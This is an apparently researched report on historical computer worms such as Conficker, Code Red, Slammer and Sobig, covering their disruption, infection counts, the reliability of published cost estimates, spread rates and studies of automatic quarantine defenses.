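Conficker was probably meant to make money from the beginning, since the first version tried to download fake antivirus software. That version also shut itself down on computers with a Ukrainian keyboard layout, perhaps because the author lived in Ukraine and wanted to avoid the local police. Some analysts suspected a government, but there was little public evidence. Nobody had publicly identified the author when the Rendon Group finished its report in 2010.

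The profit motive helps explain why Conficker was much less noticeable than earlier worms. Slammer's traffic exposed it within minutes, Blaster made computers restart, and Witty destroyed data on the machines it was using to spread. None of these worms gave its creator an obvious way to profit from an infected machine. A botnet can earn money for months, but only while the computers keep working and their owners don't remove the infection. Conficker limited its use of the processor and the network, which left many owners with no reason to suspect anything.

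### Disruption and costs

In January 2009 Conficker infected computers at the UK Ministry of Defence, including some aboard Royal Navy ships. It also infected the French navy's network and about 100 computers in the German armed forces. Hospitals in Sheffield found it on more than 800 machines. Elsewhere it infected computers attached to medical equipment and returned by USB drive after staff had removed it. The *Houston Chronicle* reported in February that the worm had shut down the city's municipal courts.

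Detailed costs are available for two English local authorities. Manchester City Council put its loss at £1.5 million in a report on the disruption, according to Softpedia (2009). The Register's *Conficker left Manchester unable to issue traffic tickets* reports that about £600,000 of this went on cleanup and consultants, and another £600,000 on new terminals. Computerworld adds £169,000 for staff to work through delayed benefit claims and council tax bills. The council also lost £43,000 because it could not issue 1,609 bus-lane fines within the 28-day legal limit.

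These items are different kinds of loss. The terminals made up 40 percent of the total, and the council kept them. The missing fines cost the council money but saved drivers the same amount. Still, the figures are much better evidence than the worldwide totals published for Conficker, because they show what one victim spent and why.

Conficker infected the network of Ealing Council in London in May 2009, seven months after the patch, probably through a USB drive. ITPro's *£1 million cost for council after Conficker infection* reports that staff had to scan about 1,800 computers and rebuild the infected ones. Four days later the worm reappeared on a single PC, and the council shut its network down again. The council also upgraded the whole network to Windows XP, so the estimated cost of around £1 million may include some equipment or software that it would eventually have bought anyway. WeLiveSecurity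 (2009) lists smaller costs, including £90,000 for 1,838 canceled parking tickets and £25,000 in lost library fines and booking fees.

Much of this disruption came from disconnecting systems to contain the worm. When Greater Manchester Police found Conficker in early 2010, the force cut itself off from the Police National Computer to protect that system, according to ITPro's *Conficker worm hits Greater Manchester Police* (2010). The force had lost no data.

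### How many computers?

Published figures for the size of Conficker differ by a factor of more than 50:

| Period | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January 2009 | 4.7 million for A, 6.7 million for B | All addresses seen so far | Porras and colleagues |
| Early February 2009 | Under 1 million for A, under 3 million for B | Active addresses | Porras and colleagues |
| Peak | 15 million | Infected computers, as estimated by F-Secure | The Rendon Group |
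| October 2009 | About 7 million | Infected systems, as estimated by Shadowserver | Piscitello |
| All of 2009 | 223 million | All addresses seen during the year | Asghari and colleagues |

Most of the difference comes from how long each count lasted. As with Code Red, a computer is counted again each time it appears under a new address. Providers in Germany typically changed a customer's address every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer could keep one for months. A week-long count would therefore show far more infections in Germany than in the Netherlands, even if both had the same number of infected machines.

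To avoid counting addresses, F-Secure added up the number of other machines that each infected machine reported infecting. Porras and colleagues found that such totals were hugely inflated. In Chile, 174,000 addresses reported 68.7 million infections, about four times the country's population. The likely reason is that the worm could reinfect machines, and the reports counted each reinfection as a new infection.

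Aben's data allow another estimate of the number of infected addresses. On 25 January 2009 the telescope recorded 1.27 million scanning addresses and a sinkhole recorded 1.51 million, but only 580,722 were on both lists. The telescope had therefore recorded 38 percent of the sinkhole's addresses. If it recorded the same share of all infected addresses, there were about 3.3 million that day. The estimate is rough, because some of the scanning came from other programs and a machine that one method missed may have been harder for the other to detect too. But it fits the count of active addresses by Porras and colleagues, and suggests the early press reports of 9 million were too high.

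### Infections that outlasted the botnet

Blocking the domain names did not stop Conficker from spreading, because infected machines could look for others to infect without instructions. Asghari and colleagues studied sinkhole records from 2009 to 2014 for 62 countries, using the average number of IP addresses seen per hour to limit the effect of machines changing addresses. In most countries infections peaked around the end of 2010, two years after the patch. They then fell by 37 percent a year in the median country. At that rate, halving the number of infections takes about 18 months, and removing 99 percent of them takes nearly ten years.

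Almost a million machines still had the worm after six years, even though its author had long since abandoned it. Owners seemed to be replacing Windows XP computers faster than Conficker was disappearing. Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national programs in which internet providers told customers about infections and helped remove them. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries got rid of Conficker faster than others.

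A computer that had kept Conficker for years was probably open to other attacks too, though some providers may have ignored the worm because its botnet no longer seemed dangerous. In late 2014, about 15 percent of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more serious botnet, also appeared in Conficker's records. Changing and shared addresses may have exaggerated the overlap, but it was still 6 percent when the researchers compared the lists day by day.

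## What the worms cost, and how far the estimates can be trusted

The worldwide damage figures for computer worms are extrapolated from small samples. For Sobig in 2003, they range from about $500 million to $37 billion, unadjusted for inflation. A few victims, such as Manchester City Council after Conficker, itemized their costs, but nobody collected such accounts for a whole outbreak. Many of the totals still cited come from two consulting firms, whose models outsiders could not inspect.

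### What counts as a cost

Cashell, Jackson and colleagues (2004) wrote *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks*, a review of the damage figures, for the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does research for the US Congress. The easiest cost to measure is the labor and materials needed to put systems back as they were, but somebody still has to decide how much of that spending to attribute to the worm. An attack may lead an organization to bring forward an upgrade it had already planned and would have paid for anyway. Manchester's new terminals and Ealing's move to Windows XP both raise this problem.

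Lost working time is harder to value. Estimators can multiply the number of idle employees by the hours lost and an hourly wage, but the employer would have paid those wages anyway. The real loss is the work people didn't do, and they often catch up on part of it later. The highest estimate for the Morris worm, $98 million, came with a claim of 8 million hours of lost access.

A business can measure lost sales by comparing its revenue with a normal period, but some customers who cannot order during the disruption may order later. Others may go to a competitor, which hurts the victim but, as Halstead and Righetti point out, can leave the economy no worse off. Adding the wages of idle staff to the full value of the sales they would have made also counts part of the loss twice.

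Damaged data has no market price. If the owner has a backup, the loss is the time it takes to restore the files. Otherwise, it depends on what the files were worth to the owner, and nobody could add that up for all the pictures ILOVEYOU overwrote.

The victim's accounts mostly leave out harm to third parties. When CSX's signals failed, the railroad had no reason to record the time that 6,500 commuters lost. Cashell and colleagues also list lost reputation, higher insurance premiums and lawsuits, which can cost a company money long after it has repaired its machines. The items that are easiest to measure may therefore be the smallest, and totals can vary widely depending on how much of the rest an estimator includes.

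### Two firms and their models

Computer Economics, the California firm behind the figure of 45 million ILOVEYOU recipients, published cost estimates for single worms and yearly totals. It collected data from its clients and other organizations, reviewed statistical reports and surveys, and followed security companies' activity reports. It used these to work out benchmarks for cleanup costs, lost productivity and revenue lost during downtime, then used a model to scale the results up to the whole world.

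The other firm, mi2g of London, said its sources were personal relationships with banks and insurers, hackers' bulletin boards and anonymous channels to criminal hackers. It took economic data from public sources and used its own secret algorithms to extrapolate worldwide. Its totals for digital attacks covered more kinds of loss, including damage to reputation and falls in share prices.

Both firms sold security services, so large numbers were good publicity. Cashell and colleagues called such estimates "anecdotal rather than statistical evidence". Their report sets the two firms' figures side by side, in billions of dollars (Klez was an email worm of the same period):

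| Worm | mi2g | Computer Economics |
|---|---|---|
| Sobig, 2003 | 30.91 | 1.10 |
| Klez, 2002 | 14.89 | 0.75 |
| Nimda, 2001 | 0.68 | 1.50 |
| Slammer, 2003 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| Code Red, 2001 | 2.62 | 2.75 |
| Melissa, 1999 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| ILOVEYOU ("Love Bug"), 2000 | 8.75 | 8.75 |

The firms' estimates differ by a factor of 28 for Sobig and 20 for Klez. Cashell and colleagues suggest that the firms used different models or defined the episodes differently, for instance by treating several versions of a worm as one attack. Combining versions can explain little of the gap for Sobig. According to Gaudin (2003), in *Virus Damage Worst on Record for August*, mi2g apparently attributed $29.7 billion to Sobig in August alone, the month when Sobig.F spread.

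Computer Economics and mi2g are unlikely to have arrived independently at the same $8.75 billion estimate for ILOVEYOU, so the match is not reassuring. Estimates of how many computers the worm infected varied at least threefold, and mi2g's figure is the average of an upper and a lower estimate. Computer Economics reviewed other people's reports and mi2g collected public data, so one firm may have used the other's figure, or both may have started from the same press story. Hovav and D'Arcy, in *The Impact of Virus Attack Announcements on the Market Value of Firms*, cite a much lower estimate of $100 million, and *Business Week* wrote of "hundreds of millions".

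Two firms working separately could still make the same mistake, such as assuming that every infected machine was out of use for a day. Their figures for Code Red are within 5 percent of each other, but they come to about $7,500 for each of the 359,000 hosts that the San Diego researchers counted, even though Code Red deleted nothing and many owners never noticed it. Computer Economics had put the number of infected servers at 975,000, which would reduce its figure to $2,800 each. If the firm used that count in its model, the overcount inflated its total.

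### How Sobig reached $65 billion

At a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing in November 2003, subcommittee chairman Fred Upton put the damage from Sobig.F at over $500 million and added that some estimates ran into the billions. Gene Green said it was at least $3 billion. Paul Gillmor, in a written statement, said it was almost $30 billion worldwide, presumably mi2g's figure from two months earlier. Anna Eshoo put the cost of all that summer's worm attacks at nearly $2 billion, less than Green's figure for Sobig alone.

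The members' figures for 2002 also differed widely. Gillmor wrote that viruses had caused nearly $50 million of damage in the United States that year, while Edward Markey cited an estimate that American companies had spent over $12 billion fighting them and cleaning up after them.

By June 2004 mi2g had raised its estimate for Sobig to $37.1 billion, according to *Worst cast worm damage estimates* (Donelan, 2004), a message to the network operators' mailing list. Tom Johansmeyer later included that figure in his dataset of published loss estimates for large cyberattacks. According to War on the Rocks, an attack qualified if it affected a significant number of companies and cost at least $800 million, after adjustment to 2023 prices at 3 percent a year. He found 21 such attacks since 1998, with losses totaling $310.4 billion.

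The Loop's *Surprising stats: the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes* lists Sobig at $65.2 billion. At 3 percent annual inflation, prices rise by a factor of 1.8 over twenty years, so this is about $36 billion in 2003 money, close to mi2g's last estimate. With the same inflation, Computer Economics' estimate of $1.1 billion would have become about $2 billion.

Halstead and Righetti explain that Johansmeyer takes the higher figure when sources disagree, partly to show that even the highest estimates imply a smaller cyber risk than many people claim. That is a sound way to set an upper limit, but it makes the entry for any one worm a poor estimate of what that worm actually cost. The entry for MyDoom, an email worm of 2004, is $66.6 billion, or about $38 billion in 2004 money. In June 2004 mi2g had estimated the cost at $22.6 billion, so a higher figure must have appeared later.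 Sobig and MyDoom together make up 42 percent of all the losses in the dataset.

Johansmeyer acknowledges that many of the estimates he uses seem to have been "recycled and republished", which gives them only "a veneer of respectability". A reader who sees the same $37 billion figure on five websites may mistake it for five independent estimates, and each repetition makes the original source harder to trace.

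The totals remain in use. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, extends the list to 24 events, still using publicly available estimates. *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026), a set of slides, gives a total of about $350 billion since 1998 and compares it with $635.8 billion in natural disaster losses in 2024 alone. The comparison holds even if the estimates of worm losses are too high, because lower figures would widen the gap.

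### Share prices, surveys and victims' accounts

Share prices are a source of evidence that security firms do not control. Researchers use the rest of the market to estimate how a company's shares would have moved without the bad news, and treat the difference between that estimate and the actual movement as the effect of the attack. Cashell and colleagues reviewed four such studies, which mostly found falls of between 1 and 5 percent in the days after the news. For the average company on the New York Stock Exchange, worth $4.4 billion, a fall of 2 percent is $88 million. This is a loss on paper, spread over thousands of investors, and the studies did not test whether prices recovered.

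Most of these attacks were unlike worms. The largest falls, of up to 15 percent, followed thefts of financial data such as credit card numbers. One of the four studies found no significant effect when the attacker had not reached confidential data. Few of the worms were built to steal such data.

Hovav and D'Arcy searched business news from 1988 to 2002 for announcements about viruses and worms. They removed cases in which the company had other important news within five days, which left 186 announcements. Over every period they tested, from the day of the announcement to 25 days afterward, the companies' shares did slightly better than expected, but the difference was not statistically significant. Leaving out Melissa and ILOVEYOU did not change the result. Hovav and D'Arcy suggested that investors had already allowed for such attacks, that the public did not understand the damage, or that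 the trade press had exaggerated it.

The method may also miss small losses. The same paper cites an estimate by ICSA Labs that Blaster cost $475,000 per company. That is about 0.01 percent of the value of an average New York company, far too little to see in a share price. A worm that hits many companies on the same day also pulls down the market that the study uses for comparison. So the study is good evidence that worms seldom did serious financial harm to large listed companies, but it can't show whether the worldwide cost was $1 billion or $10 billion.

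Surveys collect loss figures directly from victims. In 2003 the Computer Security Institute, a membership organization, and the FBI surveyed security staff at 530 American organizations, who reported losses of $201.8 million from all kinds of computer crime. Three quarters of the organizations had lost money, but only 47 percent could say how much. A single report of $60 million in denial-of-service losses made up 30 percent of the total. The organizations were not a random sample, so nobody can use their answers to estimate losses for the whole country.

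A better survey was hard to carry out. When the Census Bureau tested one, fewer than half the companies replied. Cashell and colleagues explain that victims keep quiet because they fear for their share price and reputation, and because an announcement may bring lawsuits or more attackers. Technical staff may also hide an incident from their own managers to protect their jobs.

The remaining figures, sums from named or surveyed victims, are the most reliable but cover few organizations. They can still be used to check a total. Upton told the hearing that Blaster had cost at least $525 million, which may well be too low. That is only $66 for each of the 8 million computers that Microsoft's removal tool helped clean, or ICSA's average cost for about 1,100 companies. Nineteen universities had spent nearly $300,000 each.

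Conficker's total, by contrast, looks too high. *2001-2013* (2015), a survey of major cyberattacks, cites a 2009 article's estimate of $9.1 billion, or $1,300 for each of 7 million infected machines. A council that closed its network and hired consultants could easily have spent that much per machine, but a home user who ran a free removal tool did not.

### The effect on the whole economy

Cashell and colleagues judged that a short and less than comprehensive cyberattack would probably have a fairly small effect on the national economy. In their calculation, one day's production is about 0.3 percent of a year's, and computers and software made up about 18 percent of the country's physical capital. If computers and software contribute to output in the same proportion, losing all of them for a day would reduce annual output by 18 percent of 0.3 percent, or about 0.05 percent, which was roughly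 $5 billion at the time.

The actual loss could be smaller, because businesses would make up some of the work later. It could also be much larger if other production stopped for lack of computers, but according to the report, nobody can put a figure on this dependence. The closest real case, the blackout of August 2003, caused widespread disruption with little physical damage. It cost between $6 billion and $10 billion, or about 0.1 percent of US output.

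mi2g's figure for Sobig is at least three times the cost of such a blackout, and its total for all digital attacks in 2003, $185 billion to $226 billion, is at least 18 times that cost. Even as worldwide figures, these seem far out of proportion to what people experienced. Economic growth did not visibly slow, but that is weaker evidence against the figures, because growth also hardly changed in the quarter of 1992 when Hurricane Andrew destroyed buildings and equipment worth 1 percent of US output.

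### A worst-case worm

In 2004, Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, who had both worked on the Slammer study, estimated what a much worse worm could cost the United States. In their paper, *A Worst-Case Worm*, they imagine a hostile state that spends months preparing an attack on Windows computers through flaws nobody has patched. Unlike Slammer or Sobig, the worm destroys data and leaves some machines unable to start.

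Their model is linear, which means that the total rises in direct proportion to the number of infected machines:

damage = infected computers × average loss per computer

The loss per computer is the sum of lost working time, repair time, lost data and damage to the machine. Bekker (2004), in *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*, reports that every version of the calculation assumes 50 million infected computers. Weaver and Paxson defended this number by noting that users of 8 million machines had sought Microsoft's removal tool for Blaster, even though a patch had been available almost a month before the worm.

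The total is $52 billion with the lower set of values and $103 billion with the higher set, or about $1,040 and $2,060 for each of 50 million computers. If the worm reached only 10 million computers, the lower total would be about $10 billion. The estimate leaves out attacks on critical infrastructure and secondary losses, which the two researchers considered hard to estimate and "often grossly inflated".

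Stuart Staniford, a co-author of the Warhol worm forecast, took his name off the paper because he thought the estimate was too low. Donelan suggested that it was too high. He wrote that some people already rebuilt their Windows computers a few times a year, so if owners had budgeted for that, a worm might add little to their costs. But owners who choose to rebuild a machine can pick the time and save their files first, which 50 million owners hit by a worm without warning could not do.

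A linear formula also assumes that every repair costs the same. If 50 million machines failed in the same week, technicians and spare parts would run short and the cost of each repair would rise. That supports Staniford's side, although people would make up some of the lost work later. The $50 billion figure is a guess about an event that never happened, but anyone who disagrees with an input can change it and recalculate the total, which was impossible with mi2g's model.

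The model also provides a check on the older figures. At $1,040 per computer, mi2g's $30.91 billion for Sobig would require about 30 million infected machines, each with losses as high as those from a worm designed to destroy data, although Sobig mostly sent email.

### Can bad figures still show a trend?

Halstead and Righetti reviewed the damage data in 2026 to estimate the risk of future worms. They found no method or calculation behind any of the estimates in Johansmeyer's dataset, and said they would not be surprised if those from before 2005 were too high by a factor of ten or more. They based their own cost estimates on WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms from 2017 with somewhat better evidence.

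They also tried to correct the older figures. They calculated that damage rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003 in mi2g's figures, but only 1.6-fold in the Computer Security Institute's survey with the FBI. If the 1999 total is right and the survey's growth rate applies, the damage in 2003 was $4 billion instead of $120 billion. The yearly mi2g totals that Cashell and colleagues printed rose only about tenfold, so the 46 probably comes from Johansmeyer's dataset. The lower estimate for 2003 is more believable, but it depends on the total for 1999, the year of Melissa. Published damage figures for that worm range from $80 million, in its author's plea agreement, to $1.1 billion.

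If the survey is even roughly right, Halstead and Righetti's own comparison of growth rates implies that the exaggeration in the dataset grew nearly thirtyfold in four years, so the dollar amounts cannot show a trend. They nevertheless see no reason why the exaggeration should have changed over time, so they treat the falling number of major worms after 2005 as weak evidence of a real decline.

Counting worms instead of dollars avoids part of this problem, but a worm enters the dataset only if somebody published a large enough cost figure for it. The dataset includes Mimail, an email worm of 2003. Halstead and Righetti give a count of about 21,000 infected systems for it, and mi2g put its cost at $11.5 billion, or about $550,000 per system. Even if the count is a hundred times too low, the cost per system is implausible. Blaster is missing from the 17 worms Halstead and Righetti take from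 the dataset, although Upton's figure of $525 million is about $950 million in 2023 prices, enough to qualify. Their separate evidence on how many machines each worm infected is better support for a decline, because it does not depend on cost estimates.

The table below gives the published range for each worm, not adjusted for inflation. "Low" confidence means that some independent evidence supports at least the order of magnitude, and "very low" means that no independent evidence does. A narrow range does not raise the confidence rating by itself, since the sources may have copied one another. The table omits Witty and Welchia because none of the lists discussed here includes them.

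| Worm | Published worldwide cost | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | $100,000 to $98 million | Low | Accounts from a few sites make the low millions plausible |
| Melissa, 1999 | $80 million to $1.1 billion | Low | The lower figure comes from a plea agreement |
| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | $100 million to $8.8 billion | Very low | Nobody measured infections, and the two firms' figures are identical |
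| Code Red, 2001 | $2 billion to $2.75 billion | Very low | Good count of machines, but an implausible cost for each |
| Nimda, 2001 | $0.7 billion to $1.5 billion | Very low | Undisclosed models only |
| Slammer, 2003 | $1.05 billion to $1.25 billion | Very low | Most harm came from network failures that nobody priced |
| Blaster, 2003 | At least $525 million | Low | Victims' costs and Microsoft's cleanup count suggest this much or more |
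| Sobig, 2003 | $500 million to $37 billion | Very low | The highest figures all trace back to mi2g |
| Sasser, 2004 | At least $450 million | Very low | Implied only by its place in Johansmeyer's dataset |
| Conficker, 2008–2009 | $9.1 billion | Very low | One estimate, hard to square with cheap home repairs |

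## How fast the worms spread and how fast people responded

Slammer had infected nearly all its victims about 40 minutes before anyone described its packets on the network operators' mailing list, and no human response could have been quick enough to stop it. Code Red took about seven hours to infect half of its victims, which left hours to respond, but people did not use them and nobody stopped that worm either.

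The table compares the outbreaks, with times measured from the start of each. An effective response here means the first action known to have slowed a worm, reduced its traffic or cut it off from its author on many networks. The last column gives the share of the worm's eventual victims already infected when that response came.

| Worm | Patch gap | Doubling time | Time to reach most victims | First effective response | Share infected by then |
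|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | No patch existed | Not known | Not known | 9 hours (partial patch) | Not known |
| Melissa, 1999 | No flaw used | Not known | Within 3 days | Not known | Not known |
| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | No flaw used | Not known | Within a day | Hours, varying by site | Not known |
| Code Red, 19 July 2001 | 31 days | 23 minutes | 7 hours | None before it stopped itself after 14 hours | Nearly all |
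| Nimda, 2001 | About 3 months or more | Not known | 7 hours (peak) | Not known | Not known |
| Slammer, 2003 | 185 days | 6 seconds | Under 10 minutes | 1 to 3 hours (filtering) | Over 90% |
| Blaster, 2003 | 26 days | 9 minutes | Not known | Within 8 hours | Not known |
| Witty, 2004 | 1 day | Not known | 45 minutes | Not known | Not known |
| Sasser, 2004 | 17 days | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
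| Conficker, 2008–2009 | 29 days | Not known | 2 years (peak) | 12 weeks (domain names blocked) | Not known |

The last column is mostly empty because researchers could count infected machines with a network telescope but had no similar way to count responses. Blaster is the clearest case of people reducing a worm's scanning within hours. They patched machines, disconnected them and filtered traffic at the same time, so nobody can say which helped most. Conficker's 12 weeks is a different kind of figure because blocking the domain names kept the worm's author from controlling infected machines but did not stop the worm from spreading.

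### Noticing, filtering and patching

People took between a few minutes and most of a day to notice a worm and work out what it did. Antivirus specialists needed about 10 minutes to write an update for ILOVEYOU, because every copy contained its source code. Berkeley's programmers identified two of the ways the Morris worm spread within about an hour and a half of its arrival, but took 10 hours to find its attack on the finger program.

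Warning others about a worm could take longer than analyzing it. In their study of Code Red, Moore and colleagues report that Morris released his worm at 18:00 and that his friend sent an anonymous warning at 00:34. These are evidently Pacific times, since other accounts put the warning at 3:34 a.m. Eastern. The friend sent the warning about six and a half hours after the release, and it took almost two more days to get through.

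Operators needed between one and three hours to filter Slammer, even though it was an easy worm to filter. The university in San Diego started filtering Code Red six and a half hours after the first sightings. By then, about a third of the vulnerable machines had the worm, according to the curve fitted to the outbreak.

Patching took weeks or months. Moore, Shannon and colleagues report in *Internet Quarantine* (2003) that it took sixteen days for most of Code Red's victims to fix the flaw, and that thousands still had it after six weeks. If no patch exists when a worm appears, the vendor first needs days to write and test one.

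Slammer and Witty infected nearly all their victims before people could have filtered them. Code Red, Nimda and Blaster spread over hours, slowly enough that quick, widespread filtering could have protected many machines. All the scanning worms spread too fast for owners who started patching on the day of the outbreak to prevent most of the first infections. Owners had to patch beforehand, and they had between one day and six months to do it. Whether a warning about an email worm came in time depended on office hours. It could protect an organization if it arrived before staff opened their mail, as the Federal Emergency Management Agency found with ILOVEYOU.

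### The time Code Red left

Much of the work needed to stop Code Red was complete before its corrected version appeared on 19 July 2001. The patch was a month old, and two analysts at eEye had received logs of the first version's attacks on 13 July and analyzed the worm that night. The corrected version differed in little more than its random seeds, so a filter that recognized the first version's request would probably have recognized the second's too.

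A Cisco feature let routers block only the web requests that contained a given piece of text, so a site could stop the worm while keeping its web server open to visitors. Some sites used it during the outbreak.

Code Red also spread slowly at first. In the model fitted to its probes, it had infected only about 320 of the 359,000 machines by 13:00 UTC, three hours after the first sightings, and reached 1 percent of them at about 14:20. If operators had filtered it nearly everywhere, as quickly as they later filtered Slammer, almost all of its eventual victims would still have been uninfected when the filters went in.

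That would have required somebody to raise the alarm while there was little to see. At 11 probes a second each, 320 machines would have sent the San Diego telescope about 14 probes a second, a clear signal. The researchers noticed the influx that morning and began to monitor it more closely. But the telescope was a research instrument, and there was no arrangement for using its observations to set up filters on thousands of other networks.

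### Simulating a quarantine

In *Internet Quarantine*, David Moore, Colleen Shannon, Geoffrey Voelker and Stefan Savage assumed that a worm detector existed and asked how fast it would have to react, what it should block and how many networks would have to use it.

The researchers simulated a worm that resembled Code Red. It could infect 360,000 vulnerable machines among the 2^32 internet addresses, and each infected machine sent 10 probes a second. The reaction time, R, included the time needed to detect an infection, inform all participants and switch on their filters. The researchers counted a defense as fully effective if no more than 1 percent of the vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours.

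The researchers ran each simulation at least 100 times, because luck in the first few infections makes a large difference. They judged the defense by one of the worst results, the 95th percentile, since a defense built for the average outcome would fail regularly. With no defense, the worm reached an average of 55 percent of the machines after four hours, but the 95th percentile was 80 percent.

The first version of the defense blocked addresses. When a machine became infected, every other machine learned its address a time R later and ignored its packets from then on. This worked if R was below 20 minutes.

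If an infected machine sends r = 10 probes a second and N = 360,000 machines are vulnerable, it finds victims at a rate of K = rN/2^32, or about 0.00084 per second. That is one victim every 20 minutes on average. If the machine is blocked after R seconds, it will have found K·R victims on average, and the outbreak dies out if that number is less than 1.

Moore and colleagues also write that any slower reaction would eventually let the worm infect every vulnerable machine. This doesn't follow from their model. The standard formula for the final share infected, z, is

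1 − z = e^(−K·R·z)

With a reaction time of 30 minutes, K·R is 1.5 and z is about 58 percent. Such a defense would still save some machines, but with a reaction time of two hours it would save almost none.

The other version blocked content. Once the system had a signature, a piece of data that identified the worm, every participant dropped any packet that contained it, whoever sent it. This worked with a reaction time of up to two hours, six times as long as blocking by address allowed. Because one signature covers every infected machine, the worm stops spreading as soon as the filters are on, whereas an address list needs a new entry for each machine. But if a worm changed its appearance with every copy, each copy would need a new signature, and filtering by content would be no better than filtering by address.

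Faster worms left much less time:

| Probes per second from each machine | Aim | Blocking by address | Blocking by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | At most 1% infected | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 100 | At most 10% infected | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 | Containment | Not given | 2 minutes |

A later passage in the paper gives 18 minutes as the time needed to hold the worm to 1 percent, but the table's figure of 10 percent is more likely to be correct. Because the worm probes ten times as fast as Code Red, holding it to 1 percent should require a response within a tenth of Code Red's two hours, or 12 minutes.

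The fastest worm in the table is close to Slammer in speed, which depends on the number of probes multiplied by the number of vulnerable machines. The table's worm, with 1,000 probes and 360,000 machines, has about the same product as Slammer, with 4,000 probes and 75,000 machines. So even a defense installed on every machine in the world would have had about two minutes to detect Slammer, write a signature and distribute it. The simulation also did not include the worm's own traffic, which was filling the network needed to send the signature.

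### How many networks must take part

Nobody could expect every machine to take part, so the researchers also simulated partial quarantines. They used a routing table from 19 July 2001 that listed 11,582 separately run networks, and placed in them 338,652 of the computers that Code Red had infected. They assumed that traffic took the shortest route between networks, so a participating network could block the worm's packets only if it was on their route.

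In one set of simulations, organizations filtered traffic at the edges of their own networks. With content filters and a reaction time of two hours, the worm still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines when 75 percent of these networks took part. In the other set, the largest internet providers filtered all traffic crossing their networks, including traffic between other providers' customers. The worm infected a minority of machines when the top 20 providers took part, and less than 5 percent when the top 40 did.

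Filters at the big providers worked better because so much traffic passes through them. The ten largest carried 88 percent of the paths between vulnerable machines, while filters at three quarters of the customer networks covered 75 percent. Agreement should also be easier to reach among 40 companies than among thousands, although these companies were competitors in several countries.

Even this arrangement failed against a worm that sent 100 probes a second. With the 100 largest providers taking part, at least 18 percent of the vulnerable machines became infected, however quickly the filters went up, because the worm kept spreading along unfiltered paths. The paper's figure of 0.3 percent for the paths left open counts paths between networks. By the paper's own data, 1.1 percent of paths between individual machines remained open.

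The simulation is also optimistic in assuming that the detector always works and that all participants act at the same moment. But it gives the worm unlimited bandwidth, whereas Slammer ran out after about three minutes. Even so, automatic systems would have to react within minutes and cover nearly every path, and the four researchers concluded that building them would be very difficult.

### Limiting new connections

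Williamson, a researcher at HP Laboratories in Bristol, proposed in 2002 to slow worms without identifying them first. Each computer would limit how often it could connect to machines it had not recently contacted. Most people's computers mostly connect to the same servers, so users would seldom notice the limit. A scanning worm constantly contacts new addresses, so it would reach the limit at once.

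Moore and colleagues thought this could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten if every computer had it, but that growth would remain exponential. A tenfold slowdown would lengthen Code Red's doubling time from 23 minutes to nearly four hours, giving administrators a working day or two to respond. Slammer's doubling time would rise from six seconds to one minute, and the worm would still infect half its victims in about 17 minutes, before anyone had filtered it.

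A fixed limit would do more against a very fast worm. If every infected server could contact just one new address a second, the formula would give Slammer a doubling time of 11 hours. But almost every vulnerable server would need the limit. If only half had it, the others would go on scanning at full speed, and the doubling time would rise only from 6 seconds to 12. A worm with full control of a machine could also switch off a limit that runs on that machine.

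LaBrea, a program from 2001, slowed worms by answering probes sent to unused addresses and then keeping the connection open but idle, so that the part of the worm that had sent the probe was stuck waiting. This could slow a worm like Code Red, which ran a fixed number of scanning tasks, but not one that kept scanning while it waited for replies, or Slammer, which didn't wait for replies.

### Objections to automatic blocking

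A system that reacts in two minutes leaves no time for a person to check its decisions, and some of them will be wrong. A busy mail server or a search engine collecting web pages contacts many new machines, so a detector may mistake it for an infected machine. Blocking its address then cuts off a healthy service. Filtering by content is safer because a well-chosen signature rarely matches anything but the worm, but it can still go wrong. For example, mail filters discarded warnings about ILOVEYOU because the warnings contained the worm's name.

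Blocking the port a worm uses can do harm even when the alarm is correct. Networks could close Slammer's port with very little disruption, but closing the web port to stop Code Red would have cut off ordinary websites too.

An attacker might also trigger the defense on purpose. Some denial-of-service attacks already used packets with forged sender addresses. Someone without a worm or any access to a bank's computers could forge worm probes from the bank's address, and a system that blocked addresses automatically would then cut off the bank. An attacker could also send a signature system fake attacks that contained a piece of ordinary traffic and hope that the system chose that piece as the signature.

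Each of these objections has a reasonable reply. A system can wait for a completed TCP connection before it blocks an address, since a connection is much harder to fake than a single packet, although this does not help with UDP. It can block traffic that matches a worm's content instead of closing a port, as Cisco's filter did for Code Red. It can also lift each block automatically after a few minutes unless a person confirms it. A healthy machine blocked by mistake then loses only a few minutes of service, and a real worm is still delayed for that long, which matters most at the start of an outbreak.

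Milder measures avoid some of the problem because they don't have to decide which machines are infected. Williamson's limit delays connections instead of refusing them. In their study of Slammer, Moore and colleagues recommended that critical networks divide their capacity so that a few machines could not take all of it. This would have kept an infected server from cutting off everyone else at its site, which was how Slammer caused most of its damage, though it would not have prevented any infections.

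Deciding who would run an internet-wide system is harder. *Internet Quarantine* doubted that hundreds of thousands of organizations would trust a central authority to install patches on their machines, and a central authority with the power to block traffic would need similar trust. An organization can more easily automate the defense of its own network, because it doesn't need anyone else's agreement. The paper mentions one such design, which detected infected machines inside a company and changed the firewall rules to confine them, but such a system cannot contain an epidemic by itself. Automatic defenses that could have stopped a worm worldwide needed agreement among competitors.

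These objections to fully automatic blocking carry less weight against faster worms. Code Red spread slowly enough for a person to check an alarm first, so there was little reason to accept the risk of an automatic block. Slammer spread too fast for a person to check an alarm and still stop it.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A recent case shows how the timing of patches and attacks has changed. On 21 October 2026 the PHP Foundation released patches for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70 percent of websites use. The flaws, called PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run commands on a web server without logging in. PHP2Shell was not a worm. Attackers used machines they controlled, and nobody reported that hacked servers went on to attack others by themselves.

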